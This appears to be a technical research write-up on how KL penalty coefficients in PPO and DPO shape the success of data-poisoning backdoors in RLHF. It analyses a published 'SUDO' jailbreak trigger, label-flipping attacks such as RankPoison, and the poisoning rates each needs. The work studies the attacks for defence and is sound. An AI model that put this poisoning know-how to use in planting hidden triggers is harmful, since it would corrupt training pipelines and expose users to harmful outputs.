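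The KL term keeps its full weight while the scores shrink. If poisoned labels taught the cost model to favour harmful responses by a margin of 2, that margin would reach the policy as 1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.67 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Dai and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds, and it changed from those values.

Newer pipelines often replace PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and put the KL in a separate loss term. One configuration in verl, an open training library, sets this term's coefficient to 0.001. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a vision-language model to locate items on a screen, reports that GRPO's results are highly sensitive to $\beta$. It proposes multiplying $\beta$ by the reward divided by its maximum. In a poisoned pipeline, that rule would put the heaviest penalty on whatever the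 reward model scores highest, which is the attacker's target on triggered prompts. Nobody appears to have tested the rule as a defense against poisoning.

| Pipeline | KL coefficient | How the penalty enters | Other things that change its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues' code | Starts at 0.15, adapts to a 6-nat target | Per-token charge on the reward | Normalised reward model, whitened rewards |
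| TRL's PPO trainer | 0.05, fixed | Summed over the response | Whitening off by default |
| Swift, another open library | 0.05, fixed | Same PPO method | Whitening off by default |
| Dai and colleagues | 0.1, fixed | Per-token charge on reward and cost | Pretraining loss, changing $\lambda$ |
| verl, for GRPO | 0.001 | Separate loss term | Off unless the user enables it |

With TRL's default KL coefficient of 0.05, one unit of reward offsets 20 nats of KL divergence. If a reward model's raw scores are several units apart and whitening and normalisation are off, the penalty restrains the policy very little. TRL and Swift both use the starting policy as the reference model unless the user names another, so a paper that relies on the default makes an unstated choice of reference checkpoint.

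### Reward against KL: the overoptimisation experiments

Because KL coefficients transfer poorly between experiments, the KL distance a policy has moved from its reference model may be a better basis for comparison. The main evidence on this comes from research on reward overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold standard. Its scores determined the labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

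They then optimised policies against the proxies with PPO, or used best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. The score climbs, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which delayed the peak. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion parameters, so policy size didn't upset the comparison.

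Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in one further experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty and levelled off under heavier penalties. The gold score at a given KL did not depend on the penalty coefficient, which is the basis for the claim that the penalty acts like early stopping.

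The proxy score did depend on the penalty. At the same KL, penalised runs earned more proxy reward than unpenalised ones, with no measurable gain in gold reward. This matters more for work on poisoning than the headline result, because a backdoor in a reward model is proxy reward that a clean judge would not give, so attack success should follow the proxy score rather than the gold one. We therefore can't assume that a penalised run and an early-stopped run at the same KL have equally strong backdoors, and the penalised run's may be stronger. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues did not study poisoning, but a sweep can test it directly.

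Later work has not settled the early-stopping claim. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that dividing $\beta$ by the iteration number notably improved on a fixed $\beta$. If only distance mattered, a schedule could help only by letting the policy move further from the reference model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with KL regularisation than without it. That result fits either view, because an unpenalised run that has gone past its peak will look bad even if the penalty only stops training sooner.

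*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison of PPO and a rival algorithm. It varied the penalty coefficient for both, measured reward and KL from the SFT model at the end of every run, and plotted one against the other. The two algorithms traced nearly the same curve on both datasets. A table of final rewards at one shared coefficient could easily have favoured whichever algorithm that coefficient suited.

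DPO produces similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for gold reward and found that win rates followed the same function of $d$ as the PPO runs, with half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL. Correcting for length shifted the curve but did not eliminate overoptimisation. Models with fewer parameters or smaller KL budgets also relied more on simple features such as length. A trigger word is also a simple feature, so a tight KL budget may not suppress a backdoor before it suppresses subtler preferences.

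Aouad and colleagues study how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs, and this form fitted well even when noise reversed a third of the labels. In their theory, the gain is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$, since a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

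With 42,000 pairs and $p$ at 0.01, that rule gives a budget of about 6 nats. Moving a policy from producing the target 1% of the time to always producing it uses 4.6 nats on a triggered prompt, so a budget that is sensible for clean quality can leave plenty of room for a backdoor. The value of $p$ is a guess. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training policies, so their results are not evidence about whether PPO's penalty behaves like early stopping.

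### Realised KL, measured twice

Realised KL has several advantages as a common measure. Its unit does not change with the reward scale, it reflects the optimisation budget as well as the penalty, and anyone with the two checkpoints can compute it. For a set of $n$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{ref}(y_i\mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

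with each log ratio summed over the whole response. The responses must come from the policy. Scoring the responses in the preference dataset gives a different quantity, and DPO users may be tempted to report it because DPO generates no responses of its own. TRL logs the right figure for PPO as "objective/kl". It also logs an approximate KL between consecutive versions of the policy, and its documentation warns that the two are not the same.

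Because triggered prompts are rare, an average over all prompts can hide even a strong backdoor. Take a policy that raises the target from 1% to 90% of responses on triggered prompts. If the mix of responses within each class stays the same, the cost is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.99} = 4.05 - 0.23 \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}$$

and any other way of reaching 90% costs more. If 1% of prompts carry the trigger, this adds only 0.04 nats to the overall average. Against a clean KL of around 6 nats, the level Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, it would vanish in the difference between two random seeds. Measuring the same held-out prompts with and without the trigger avoids this, and it is cheap. In this example the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 2 nats from the split between target and safe responses alone, so 200 triggered prompts give a standard error of about 0.14,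 or somewhat more once variation within each class comes in.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so they advise against using KL to compare different optimisation algorithms. They also point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and a backdoor fits that description fairly well. Realised KL is therefore a good basis for comparing PPO runs with each other, or DPO runs with each other, but when comparing PPO with DPO it is safer to match runs on clean quality.

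The definition of KL should also include the sampling temperature, because a KL measured at TRL's default temperature of 0.7 is not directly comparable with one measured at 1. The PPO code that Hugging Face reproduced divides the logits by the sampling temperature before it computes log probabilities. In an informal test, leaving out this step made the KL rise faster than expected.

### Running the sweep

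A fair sweep fixes everything upstream of the policy, using one set of poisoned pairs and one reward model trained on them for every PPO run. The reward model's margin on triggered prompts and the spread of its scores within each class should be measured after any normalisation and clipping. If the dataset has been cut down, it is also worth checking that the reward model learned anything. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance whatever the model's size, and that extra epochs over the same pairs did not help. Freezing the reward model removes much accidental variation but ties the conclusions to one training run, so the central setting is worth repeating with a second reward model. In DPO, the equivalent is to fix the pairs and their order.

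The coefficients should then span the range where the policy's behaviour changes. The log-odds formula puts the 50% point at the margin divided by the reference model's log-odds against the target. In the running example, that point was at a coefficient of 0.43, so a grid of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 would cover both sides of it. The run at zero is the most informative because it shows how far the policy can move within the optimisation budget when there is no penalty. If it ends at the same KL as the run at 0.4, the penalty was not what limited the policy's movement in the 0.4 run.

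A fair sweep varies the optimisation budget separately, with $\beta$ held at a central value. Two further learning rates are usually enough, since checkpoints saved throughout each run already show the effect of training length. Realised KL should be plotted against steps for every run. A curve that has flattened suggests that the penalty, or a decaying learning rate, has stopped the policy from moving further. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the run ended before the penalty could stop that movement. Seemingly minor settings are also part of the optimisation budget. Hugging Face traced one discrepancy to the different ways PyTorch and TensorFlow implement the Adam optimiser. With nominally the same settings, PyTorch's version made early updates about six times as large, measured by the approximate KL between policies. On the larger of two GPT-2 models the KL spiked, reaching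 17.5 nats in one seed, despite a controller aiming for 6.

The reference model needs its own arm, again with everything else fixed. KL is measured from the reference, so two policies that are each 5 nats from different references may be quite different from each other. Also measuring every policy's KL from one clean SFT checkpoint, whatever reference it trained against, gives the runs a common baseline.

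Every setting also needs a clean control that uses the same prompts and responses with correct labels and no trigger. Leaving the trigger in and correcting only the labels would train the policy to behave well when the trigger is present, making the attack look stronger than it is. Six coefficients, two more learning rates and one more reference model make nine settings. With a control for each setting and five seeds, that comes to 90 runs, compared with 360 for a full grid over the same values.

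The runs should then be matched before they are compared. One way is to pick, from each run, the saved checkpoint whose realised KL on clean prompts is closest to a chosen value, which isolates the effect of the penalty. Matching on triggered prompts would be circular, because the KL there largely determines the success rate. The other way is to match on clean quality, which is closer to what developers do and shows what they would have shipped. Dai and colleagues, for example, compared checkpoints from different steps of the same run to find one that was well trained but not over-optimised, using human judgments on a small test set and a trained scoring model. The two methods can give different results, so it is better to report both.

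Matching on clean KL also tests the early-stopping claim for backdoors. The test compares the backdoor success rate of the run at $\beta = 0.4$ with that of the unpenalised run at the step where its clean KL is the same. Equal rates would mean the penalty adds nothing beyond early stopping. A higher rate in the penalised run would fit the proxy-reward result in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Uncertainty estimates should account for variation between training runs as well as between prompts. If 90 of 100 triggered prompts show the target, a 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, but this covers only the choice of prompts, not how another training run might have differed. Near the 50% point, runs that differ only in seed may land on either side of it. Five seeds with success rates of 4%, 9%, 60%, 88% and 93% average 51%, which describes none of the five policies. A paper should show the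 result for each seed, and any interval around a mean should come from resampling seeds first and then prompts.

### How mistakes show up in the results

Degenerate text is the most common pitfall at small $\beta$. A policy that has moved far from the reference model may produce repetitive or incoherent responses. An automatic judge that checks only for refusals counts these as successful attacks, so the success rate also rises on prompts without the trigger and in the clean control. A judge that checks for usable harmful instructions counts them as failures, so the success rate rises as $\beta$ falls and then drops at the smallest values, as if a very weak penalty protected the model. Scoring responses with a clean reward model, as Rando and Tramèr did, can also make gibberish look like a successful attack, because gibberish and harmful text can both score low. Adding a judge category for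 incoherent text and reading a few dozen responses at each end of the grid solves most of this.

Saturation at either 100% or 0% success hides the effect of $\beta$. If every coefficient gives 100% success, the sweep has stayed on one side of the crossover and supports only the conclusion that $\beta$ did not matter within the range tested. Success rates of 99.6% and 99.99% are hard to tell apart on 200 prompts, yet they differ by 3.7 nats of log-odds. Widening the grid or lowering the poisoning rate makes the effect visible again. So does recording the probability the policy gives to a fixed set of target responses, which keeps changing after the success rate has levelled off.

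Differences in training length can reverse the apparent effect of the penalty. Many trainers stop when the KL passes a limit. Under this rule, the run at $\beta = 0.05$ might stop after 300 steps while the run at $\beta = 0.5$ continues for 3,000, so the lightly penalised policy sees a tenth as many triggered prompts. The success rate then rises with $\beta$, and a reader may conclude that the penalty helps the attacker. Reporting each run's step count beside its success rate reveals the difference in training length.

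Changes in reward scale can produce a false threshold in the poisoning rate. If an experimenter retrains the reward model at each rate without renormalising it, the spread of its scores may change along with the backdoor. Part of the apparent effect of more poison is then a change in the effective penalty. When this happens, the realised KL on clean prompts differs between poisoning rates, although it should barely change.

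### What a paper must report

- The exact objective, including whether the code sums or averages the KL over tokens, which estimator it uses, and the final value of $\beta$ if it changes.
- Reward normalisation, whitening and clipping, with the margin and the spread of scores on triggered prompts after all of them.
- The reference checkpoint, and how often it already shows the target behaviour on triggered prompts.
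- The optimiser, learning rate, epochs, steps and any auxiliary loss, with the rule for choosing the final checkpoint.
- Realised KL in nats per response, separately for triggered and clean prompts, with the sampling temperature and mean response length.
- Success rates with and without the trigger, for the poisoned runs and the clean control, seed by seed, and the share of responses judged incoherent.

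## The KL coefficient in PPO experiments with poisoned reward models

Two studies from 2023 followed poisoned preference pairs through both reward-model training and PPO. In one, Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 flipped pairs to push a reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts below chance, but about 2,100 to change the policy. The KL penalty may explain this tenfold gap, because it acts only in the PPO stage. Neither study reports its KL coefficient, so this explanation can only be judged indirectly, by how large a coefficient the gap would require and whether the training runs showed signs that the penalty limited changes to the policy.

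### The gap between reward model and policy

Rando and Tramèr used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, and the open-source Safe-RLHF code from Dai and colleagues. They poisoned randomly chosen harmlessness pairs, using the word "SUDO" as the trigger. They then ran SFT on the preferred responses from the whole dataset, including the poisoned pairs, and built both the reward model and the policy from the resulting model. They included poisoned data in SFT for convenience, and report in a footnote, without giving figures, that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean.

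They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger. The percentages below are the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response that human annotators preferred.

| Poisoning rate | Flipped pairs (approx.) | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
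| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

At 0.5% poisoning, the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs falls to 42.5%, which means it scores the harmful response higher in 57.5% of them, not far above chance. At 5% poisoning that share rises to 71.8%, close to the model's accuracy on clean prompts, and more poison adds very little. The reward model is therefore only partly inverted at 0.5%, the rate at which people usually describe it as broken. Some of the gap between the two stages comes from comparing a partial backdoor in the reward model with a complete one in the policy.

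Rando and Tramèr also plotted the reward margin on each test pair and found that reward models grew more confident in the wrong ordering as the poisoning rate rose. The KL coefficient divides this margin, but they normalised both axes before plotting, so the figures don't show it in units of reward.

The PPO stage ran for one epoch and used a 7B reward model for policies of both sizes. The backdoor emerged at 5% poisoning for both sizes and became stronger at 10%. In the published sample outputs, the policies trained at 1% and 4% still refuse or dodge triggered prompts. Average reward on clean prompts held steady throughout. SFT alone on the same poisoned data, at 5% and 10%, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts, so PPO must have moved the successfully backdoored policies far from their reference models on triggered prompts.

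Two changes brought the threshold down to 3%. The attack succeeded with a second PPO epoch, though less strongly than at 5%. It also succeeded when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but that backdoor generalised poorly to other harmful subjects.

### How large a coefficient the gap would require

Rando and Tramèr give the standard penalised objective, with an added supervised loss on a pretraining dataset. They do not state which KL coefficient they chose or whether every run used it. The description of SPY Lab's *poisoned-rlhf-7b-SUDO-10*, the public release of the 7B policy trained at 10% poisoning, gives the trigger and the poisoning rate but no training settings. The released code is the most likely source for the coefficient, although a script's default may differ from the value used in a published run.

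Other uses of the Safe-RLHF code suggest a range for the KL coefficient but don't settle its value. Dai and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments. A configuration file from an unrelated PPO run on a 1-billion-parameter OPT model sets it to 0.02. A public copy of a launch script from PKU-Alignment, the team behind Safe-RLHF, sets it to 0.01, but the script is for a variant of PPO with a safety constraint, and whoever copied it may have edited it. Both files also turn off reward normalisation and clip scores only beyond ±50, so the raw reward margin would reach the policy unchanged.

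We can estimate which of these values would make the penalty responsible for the gap. If the score differences on triggered pairs follow a normal distribution, the accuracies in the table imply an average margin in favour of the harmful response of 0.19 standard deviations at 0.5% poisoning, 0.30 at 3%, 0.51 at 4%, 0.58 at 5% and 0.61 at 10%. The standard deviation is unknown, but it would be roughly 1.2 for a reward model that is right 73% of the time and roughly well calibrated. With a reference model that gives harmful answers to 1% of triggered prompts, the two-class formula produces these predictions.

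| Poisoning rate | Estimated margin | Harmful answers at $\beta = 0.02$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ | At $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.23 | 99.9% | 9% | 3% |
| 3% | 0.36 | over 99.9% | 27% | 6% |
| 4% | 0.62 | over 99.9% | 83% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.69 | over 99.9% | 91% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.73 | over 99.9% | 94% | 28% |

At a KL coefficient of 0.02, the penalty can't explain why the backdoor failed to transfer at low poisoning rates. Even the small reward margin at 0.5% poisoning would make the policy give harmful answers almost every time if PPO reached its optimum. At 0.1, the penalty alone would produce a threshold between 3% and 4% poisoning, close to the observed one, and at about 0.14 the threshold would be between 4% and 5%. Without knowing which coefficient the experiment used, we can't tell whether the penalty explains the failure at low poisoning rates.

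These predictions are rough because they assume that scores are equally spread among harmful and safe responses, and that the reference model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, as in the running example. An SFT model trained partly on poisoned pairs may well give them more often. At a starting rate of 10%, the penalty would need a coefficient of about 0.3, three times what Dai and colleagues used, to place the threshold between 4% and 5%. The required coefficient would also be higher for an overconfident reward model, whose scores are more spread out, and lower for a starting rate well below 1%.

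Greedy decoding probably makes the threshold look sharper than it is. Rando and Tramèr took the most probable token at every step. With a KL coefficient of 0.14, the predicted rate of harmful answers under random sampling is 45% at 4% poisoning and 59% at 5% poisoning. Under greedy decoding, the first policy may give almost no harmful answers, while the second may give them nearly always. A backdoor that grows gradually with the poisoning rate could therefore appear to emerge at 5%.

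### Signs of a loose penalty and a short run

The sample outputs suggest that the penalty did not keep the policies very close to the reference model. Rando and Tramèr list answers to eight randomly chosen harmful prompts, with and without the trigger. Without the trigger, the 7B policy trained on clean data replied "Sorry, what?" to six of the eight, and the 7B policy trained at 10% poisoning replied to all eight with only an ellipsis. With the trigger, the 13B policy trained at 10% poisoning answered "Sure thing!" to four of the eight.

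A policy that gives one stock reply to nearly everything is usually far from its reference model. If the SFT model produced a bare ellipsis once in 10,000 responses, a policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the SFT model. The penalty would be about 0.9 units of reward at a KL coefficient of 0.1, and less than 0.2 at a coefficient of 0.02. Greedy decoding also weakens this inference, since it doesn't show how often the policy would sample that reply. The reward for evasion on clean prompts may also have been much larger than the margin on triggered ones. The same penalty could then be too weak to prevent the collapse but strong enough to block the backdoor.

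The run with two PPO epochs is better evidence because we can interpret it without knowing the KL coefficient. If the penalty had kept the policy from learning the backdoor at 3% poisoning, the policy would have been near the optimum of the penalised objective after one epoch, and a second epoch would have changed little. But the backdoor appeared after the second epoch. If both runs used the same coefficient, the one-epoch policy had not reached its optimum, and the short training was at least part of the reason it didn't learn the backdoor.

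Two epochs at a 3% poisoning rate produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, even though the policy encountered triggered prompts about 2,550 times rather than about 2,130. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts. The estimated margins fit that conclusion, since the margin at 3% is about half as large as at 5%. But the encounters in the second epoch came after a full epoch in which clean prompts had trained the policy to refuse, so they may have strengthened the backdoor less. This comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the poisoning rate.

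### Exploration and label noise

In this design, a higher poisoning rate both strengthens the reward model's backdoor and increases the number of triggered prompts in the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr point out that the extra triggered prompts help the policy find the harmful behaviour. If the policy generates one response per prompt and starts with a 1% chance of a harmful answer, one epoch would yield about two harmful responses for the reward model to reinforce at 0.5% poisoning, and about 21 at 5%. With so few rewarded examples at 0.5%, the backdoor could fail to transfer whatever the KL coefficient.

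Clean prompts make exploration harder. At 0.5% poisoning, there are 199 clean prompts for each triggered one, and the policy earns reward for refusing nearly all of them. If it settles on a stock refusal early, it may stop producing harmful answers to triggered prompts before it learns that such answers earn high reward when the trigger is present.

A heavier KL penalty could therefore help the attacker. By keeping the policy close to the reference model, it would preserve some of the variety in the policy's answers, including the harmful ones that PPO needs to sample. A larger coefficient would still make the optimum less favourable to the attacker, but a short run might get closer to that optimum. Nobody appears to have tested this. Rando and Tramèr worried that training on harmlessness alone would teach the policy to abstain, so they added the helpfulness comparisons to both stages at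 3% poisoning. The backdoor generalised no better, which is weak evidence against the idea, though the added prompts may also have made triggered prompts a smaller share of training.

Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that RLHF tolerates poisoning because it already tolerates noisy labels, which are common because annotators often disagree. PPO uses no labels, so label noise can affect it only indirectly, through the reward model's margin. If annotators agree on a preference only 73% of the time, the best-fitting margin for that preference is about 1, however many pairs the reward model is trained on.

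Noise also makes the simulated attacker weaker than a real one. Swapping the labels on random pairs preserves the original annotator's mistakes, so wherever the annotator accidentally preferred the more harmful response, the swapped label favours the safe one. A real attacker would read both responses and pick the harmful one every time. To approximate this, Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the pairs with the largest difference in harm according to a clean reward model. At 3% poisoning, this cut the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random pairs, though at 0.5% it was slightly less effective than random selection. For some budgets, an attacker who chooses pairs carefully could corrupt the reward model about as much with 3% of the data as random selection does with 5%.

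### Longer answers as the target

In the other study, *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose a target that the reference model can already produce easily. They tried to make a model give longer answers without making it less safe, because providers charge by the token. They ran SFT on LLaMA-7B with Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instruction-following examples, which they left unpoisoned, and trained the reward model on harmlessness labels from a set of about 330,000 comparisons. Their attacker can see the whole dataset and flip labels but cannot write prompts or responses.

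The RankPoison attack starts with pairs in which the preferred response is shorter, keeps those whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, and flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. At a 5% poisoning rate, 73.1% of test prompts got a longer answer from the tuned policy than from a policy trained on clean data, compared with 57.1% when the attacker flipped randomly chosen pairs with a shorter preferred response. Average length rose from 63 tokens to 86. The share of answers that a moderation model classified as harmful rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random flips.

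The reward model changed much less than those results suggest. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and RankPoison raised that figure only to 50.2%, which is neutral on length. The attack seems mainly to have removed a preference for short answers, yet the policy still changed substantially. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, by contrast, a reward model that scored the harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs was not enough to change the policy substantially.

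One likely reason for the difference is that making answers longer requires much less KL divergence from the reference model than making them harmful. In a simple model of length, the reference model stops after each sentence with probability 0.4, so its answers average 2.5 sentences. A policy whose answers are 36% longer, as RankPoison's were, would stop with probability about 0.29. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.08 nats per answer, compared with 4.6 nats for the switch to harmful answers. Exploration is also easy, because some of the policy's ordinary answers are already longer than others.

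Wang and colleagues took all their hyperparameters from Safe-RLHF's default scripts and did not vary the KL coefficient. If the default was 0.02, as the unrelated configuration file suggests, the penalty for the longer answers was about 0.002 units of reward. Even at a coefficient of 0.1, it would have been less than 0.01. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a KL penalty protects against poisoning, since no plausible coefficient would have penalized the longer answers heavily.

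The RankPoison results show that a threshold in the poisoning rate can arise for reasons other than the KL penalty. At 1% poisoning, neither RankPoison nor random flipping made most answers longer, and RankPoison needed at least 3% to do so. The most likely cause is the reward model's margin, because the clean labels favour short answers and 1% of flipped labels is probably too few to cancel that preference. It is therefore worth checking the margin before attributing a threshold of a few percent in a PPO experiment to the KL penalty.

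In a further test, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour responses with more exclamation marks. Exclamation marks then appeared in 76.3% of the tuned policy's responses, compared with 1.7% for the policy trained on clean data. If the SFT model used them about as rarely as that baseline did, the KL divergence from the SFT model was at least 2.6 nats per response. The policy thus learned a behaviour that was rare and required a fairly large KL divergence after a single epoch of training with a poisoned reward model. However, this attack had no trigger, so the policy could discover the rewarded behaviour on any prompt. With a trigger on 5% of prompts, it would have had a twentieth as many chances. The contrast with the jailbreak backdoor fits the exploration explanation better than the penalty explanation, although the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison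 to be decisive.

Wang and colleagues also ran a backdoor version in which the trigger was any question beginning with "How". The poisoned policy gave longer answers than the clean one on 70.2% of these questions, but also on 54.4% of other questions. The average answer grew by about 16 tokens on "How" questions and by 9 on the rest, even though the reward model's preference for length barely changed on the rest. Much of the behaviour therefore leaked into clean prompts during PPO, presumably through shared parameters. When runs are matched on clean KL, part of the policy's movement on clean prompts may come from the attack.

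More PPO training strengthened this attack too. With the same reward model, policies trained for two or three epochs gave longer answers than those trained for one. The reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the policy's behavior. A reward model trained for one epoch preferred longer responses more often than one trained for two, but the policy trained with it gave shorter answers.

### Evidence from later studies

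As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied the KL coefficient in PPO while keeping the poisoned reward model fixed. Later work has mostly applied the jailbreak backdoor to other training methods. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies it to DPO and three other methods that train directly on preference data. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that attacks on PPO require poisoning at least 4% of the data, compared with as little as 0.5% for DPO.

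*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks the model's answers. On triggered prompts, its attack gives harmful responses large positive rewards and refusals negative ones, and it succeeds with less than 2% poisoned training data. A large reward margin that favours the target from the start should overcome a given KL penalty more easily, and it should also make each harmful response the policy produces have a larger effect on training. The lower threshold is therefore consistent with both explanations.

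One extra epoch lowered the poisoning threshold from 5% to 3%, so 5% is not a fixed property of PPO. Rando and Tramèr's experiments are too narrow to establish their suggestion that RLHF may be inherently robust to small amounts of poison, because they tested a single pipeline with an unreported KL penalty. The existing results also don't show that a larger KL coefficient would protect a developer, or how far the threshold would move if the coefficient changed.

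A fairly small experiment could separate the explanations by starting from the setting where the backdoor narrowly fails (3% poisoning and one epoch), keeping the reward model fixed, and changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the run | If the KL penalty was the limit | If exploration was the limit | If training was too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the KL coefficient to a tenth | Backdoor appears | Little change, or a weaker backdoor if the policy collapses sooner | Little change |
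| Train for several more epochs | No change once realised KL on triggered prompts levels off | Backdoor appears late and only in some seeds | Backdoor appears steadily |
| Start from a policy that sometimes gives the target answer, with the reference model unchanged | No change in where the run ends | Backdoor appears | Backdoor appears sooner |

More than one explanation may be correct, and the two-epoch result already suggests that training length is part of the answer. The third test is the most useful for isolating the effect of the penalty, because it changes how often PPO encounters the target without changing the optimum. It requires a PPO implementation that accepts a starting policy different from the reference model, as many do.

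Rando and Tramèr released poisoned reward models and tuned policies, so a sweep over the KL coefficient would need only the PPO runs. Anyone who also has the matching SFT checkpoint, or can retrain it, can sample from a released policy and estimate its realised KL from that checkpoint on triggered and clean prompts. The penalty looks loose in the sample outputs, and a KL of 10 nats or more on clean prompts would confirm this, whatever coefficient the original runs used.

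## Beta in DPO experiments with poisoned preference pairs

Researchers have tested the effect of changing the KL coefficient on poisoned data for DPO, but not for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained on poisoned preference pairs at several values of $\beta$ and found that the backdoor grew stronger as $\beta$ fell. However, the result comes from one model and one optimiser, and most of the measurements needed to interpret it are missing.

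### The sweep on Llama 2

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had used with PPO, poisoned in the same way. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, with SFT and then DPO. Both stages trained LoRA adapters (small matrices added to a frozen model) of rank 8. The optimiser was RMSProp, with a learning rate of $1.41\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, so one epoch took about 2,660 updates. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 except when sweeping it.

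Each policy answered 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the answers, and the poison score was the drop in reward when the trigger was present. GPT-4 also rated the answers for harmfulness, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

The sweep used Llama 2 with 4% or 5% poisoning, but it is unclear from the caption whether it covered both rates. Pathmanathan and colleagues plot the results on both measures but don't tabulate them, and they don't give the coefficients or the size of the effect in the text. They attribute the trend to a lower $\beta$ letting the policy move further from the reference model. That is plausible, but they did not measure realised KL, so the sweep doesn't show how far each policy moved.

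Clean quality is also missing, and the poison score may not reveal a drop in it. The score is the difference between two rewards, so a policy that became harmful on every prompt would score about zero.

They also report no repeated seeds, but their other results give a rough idea of the noise. With 0.1% random poisoning (about 43 pairs), GPT-4's average rating of Llama 2 moved between 1.72 and 2.30, in no consistent direction, as training went from two epochs to five. Rating differences of a few tenths between two values of $\beta$ would therefore mean little.

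### How beta acts on each pair

As before, write $\Delta$ for the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{DPO} = -\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A smaller $\beta$ reduces the outer factor in every update, but it also lets each pair contribute for longer, because the pair's weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, starts at 0.5 and falls more slowly as $\Delta$ grows.

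These two effects pull in opposite directions, so a lower $\beta$ need not mean more movement in a run of fixed length. The simplest case is a single pair with a constant gradient direction, trained by plain gradient descent. If $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, in suitable units, the gap satisfies

$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = \beta^2 t$$

An optimiser that rescales gradients removes the outer factor, and the right-hand side becomes $\beta t$.

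| Setting | $\Delta$ at $t=1$ | $t=10$ | $t=100$ | $t=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$, either optimiser | 0.44 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| $\beta=0.1$, plain gradient descent | 0.05 | 0.49 | 4.4 | 22 |
| $\beta=0.1$, outer factor removed | 0.49 | 4.4 | 22 | 46 |

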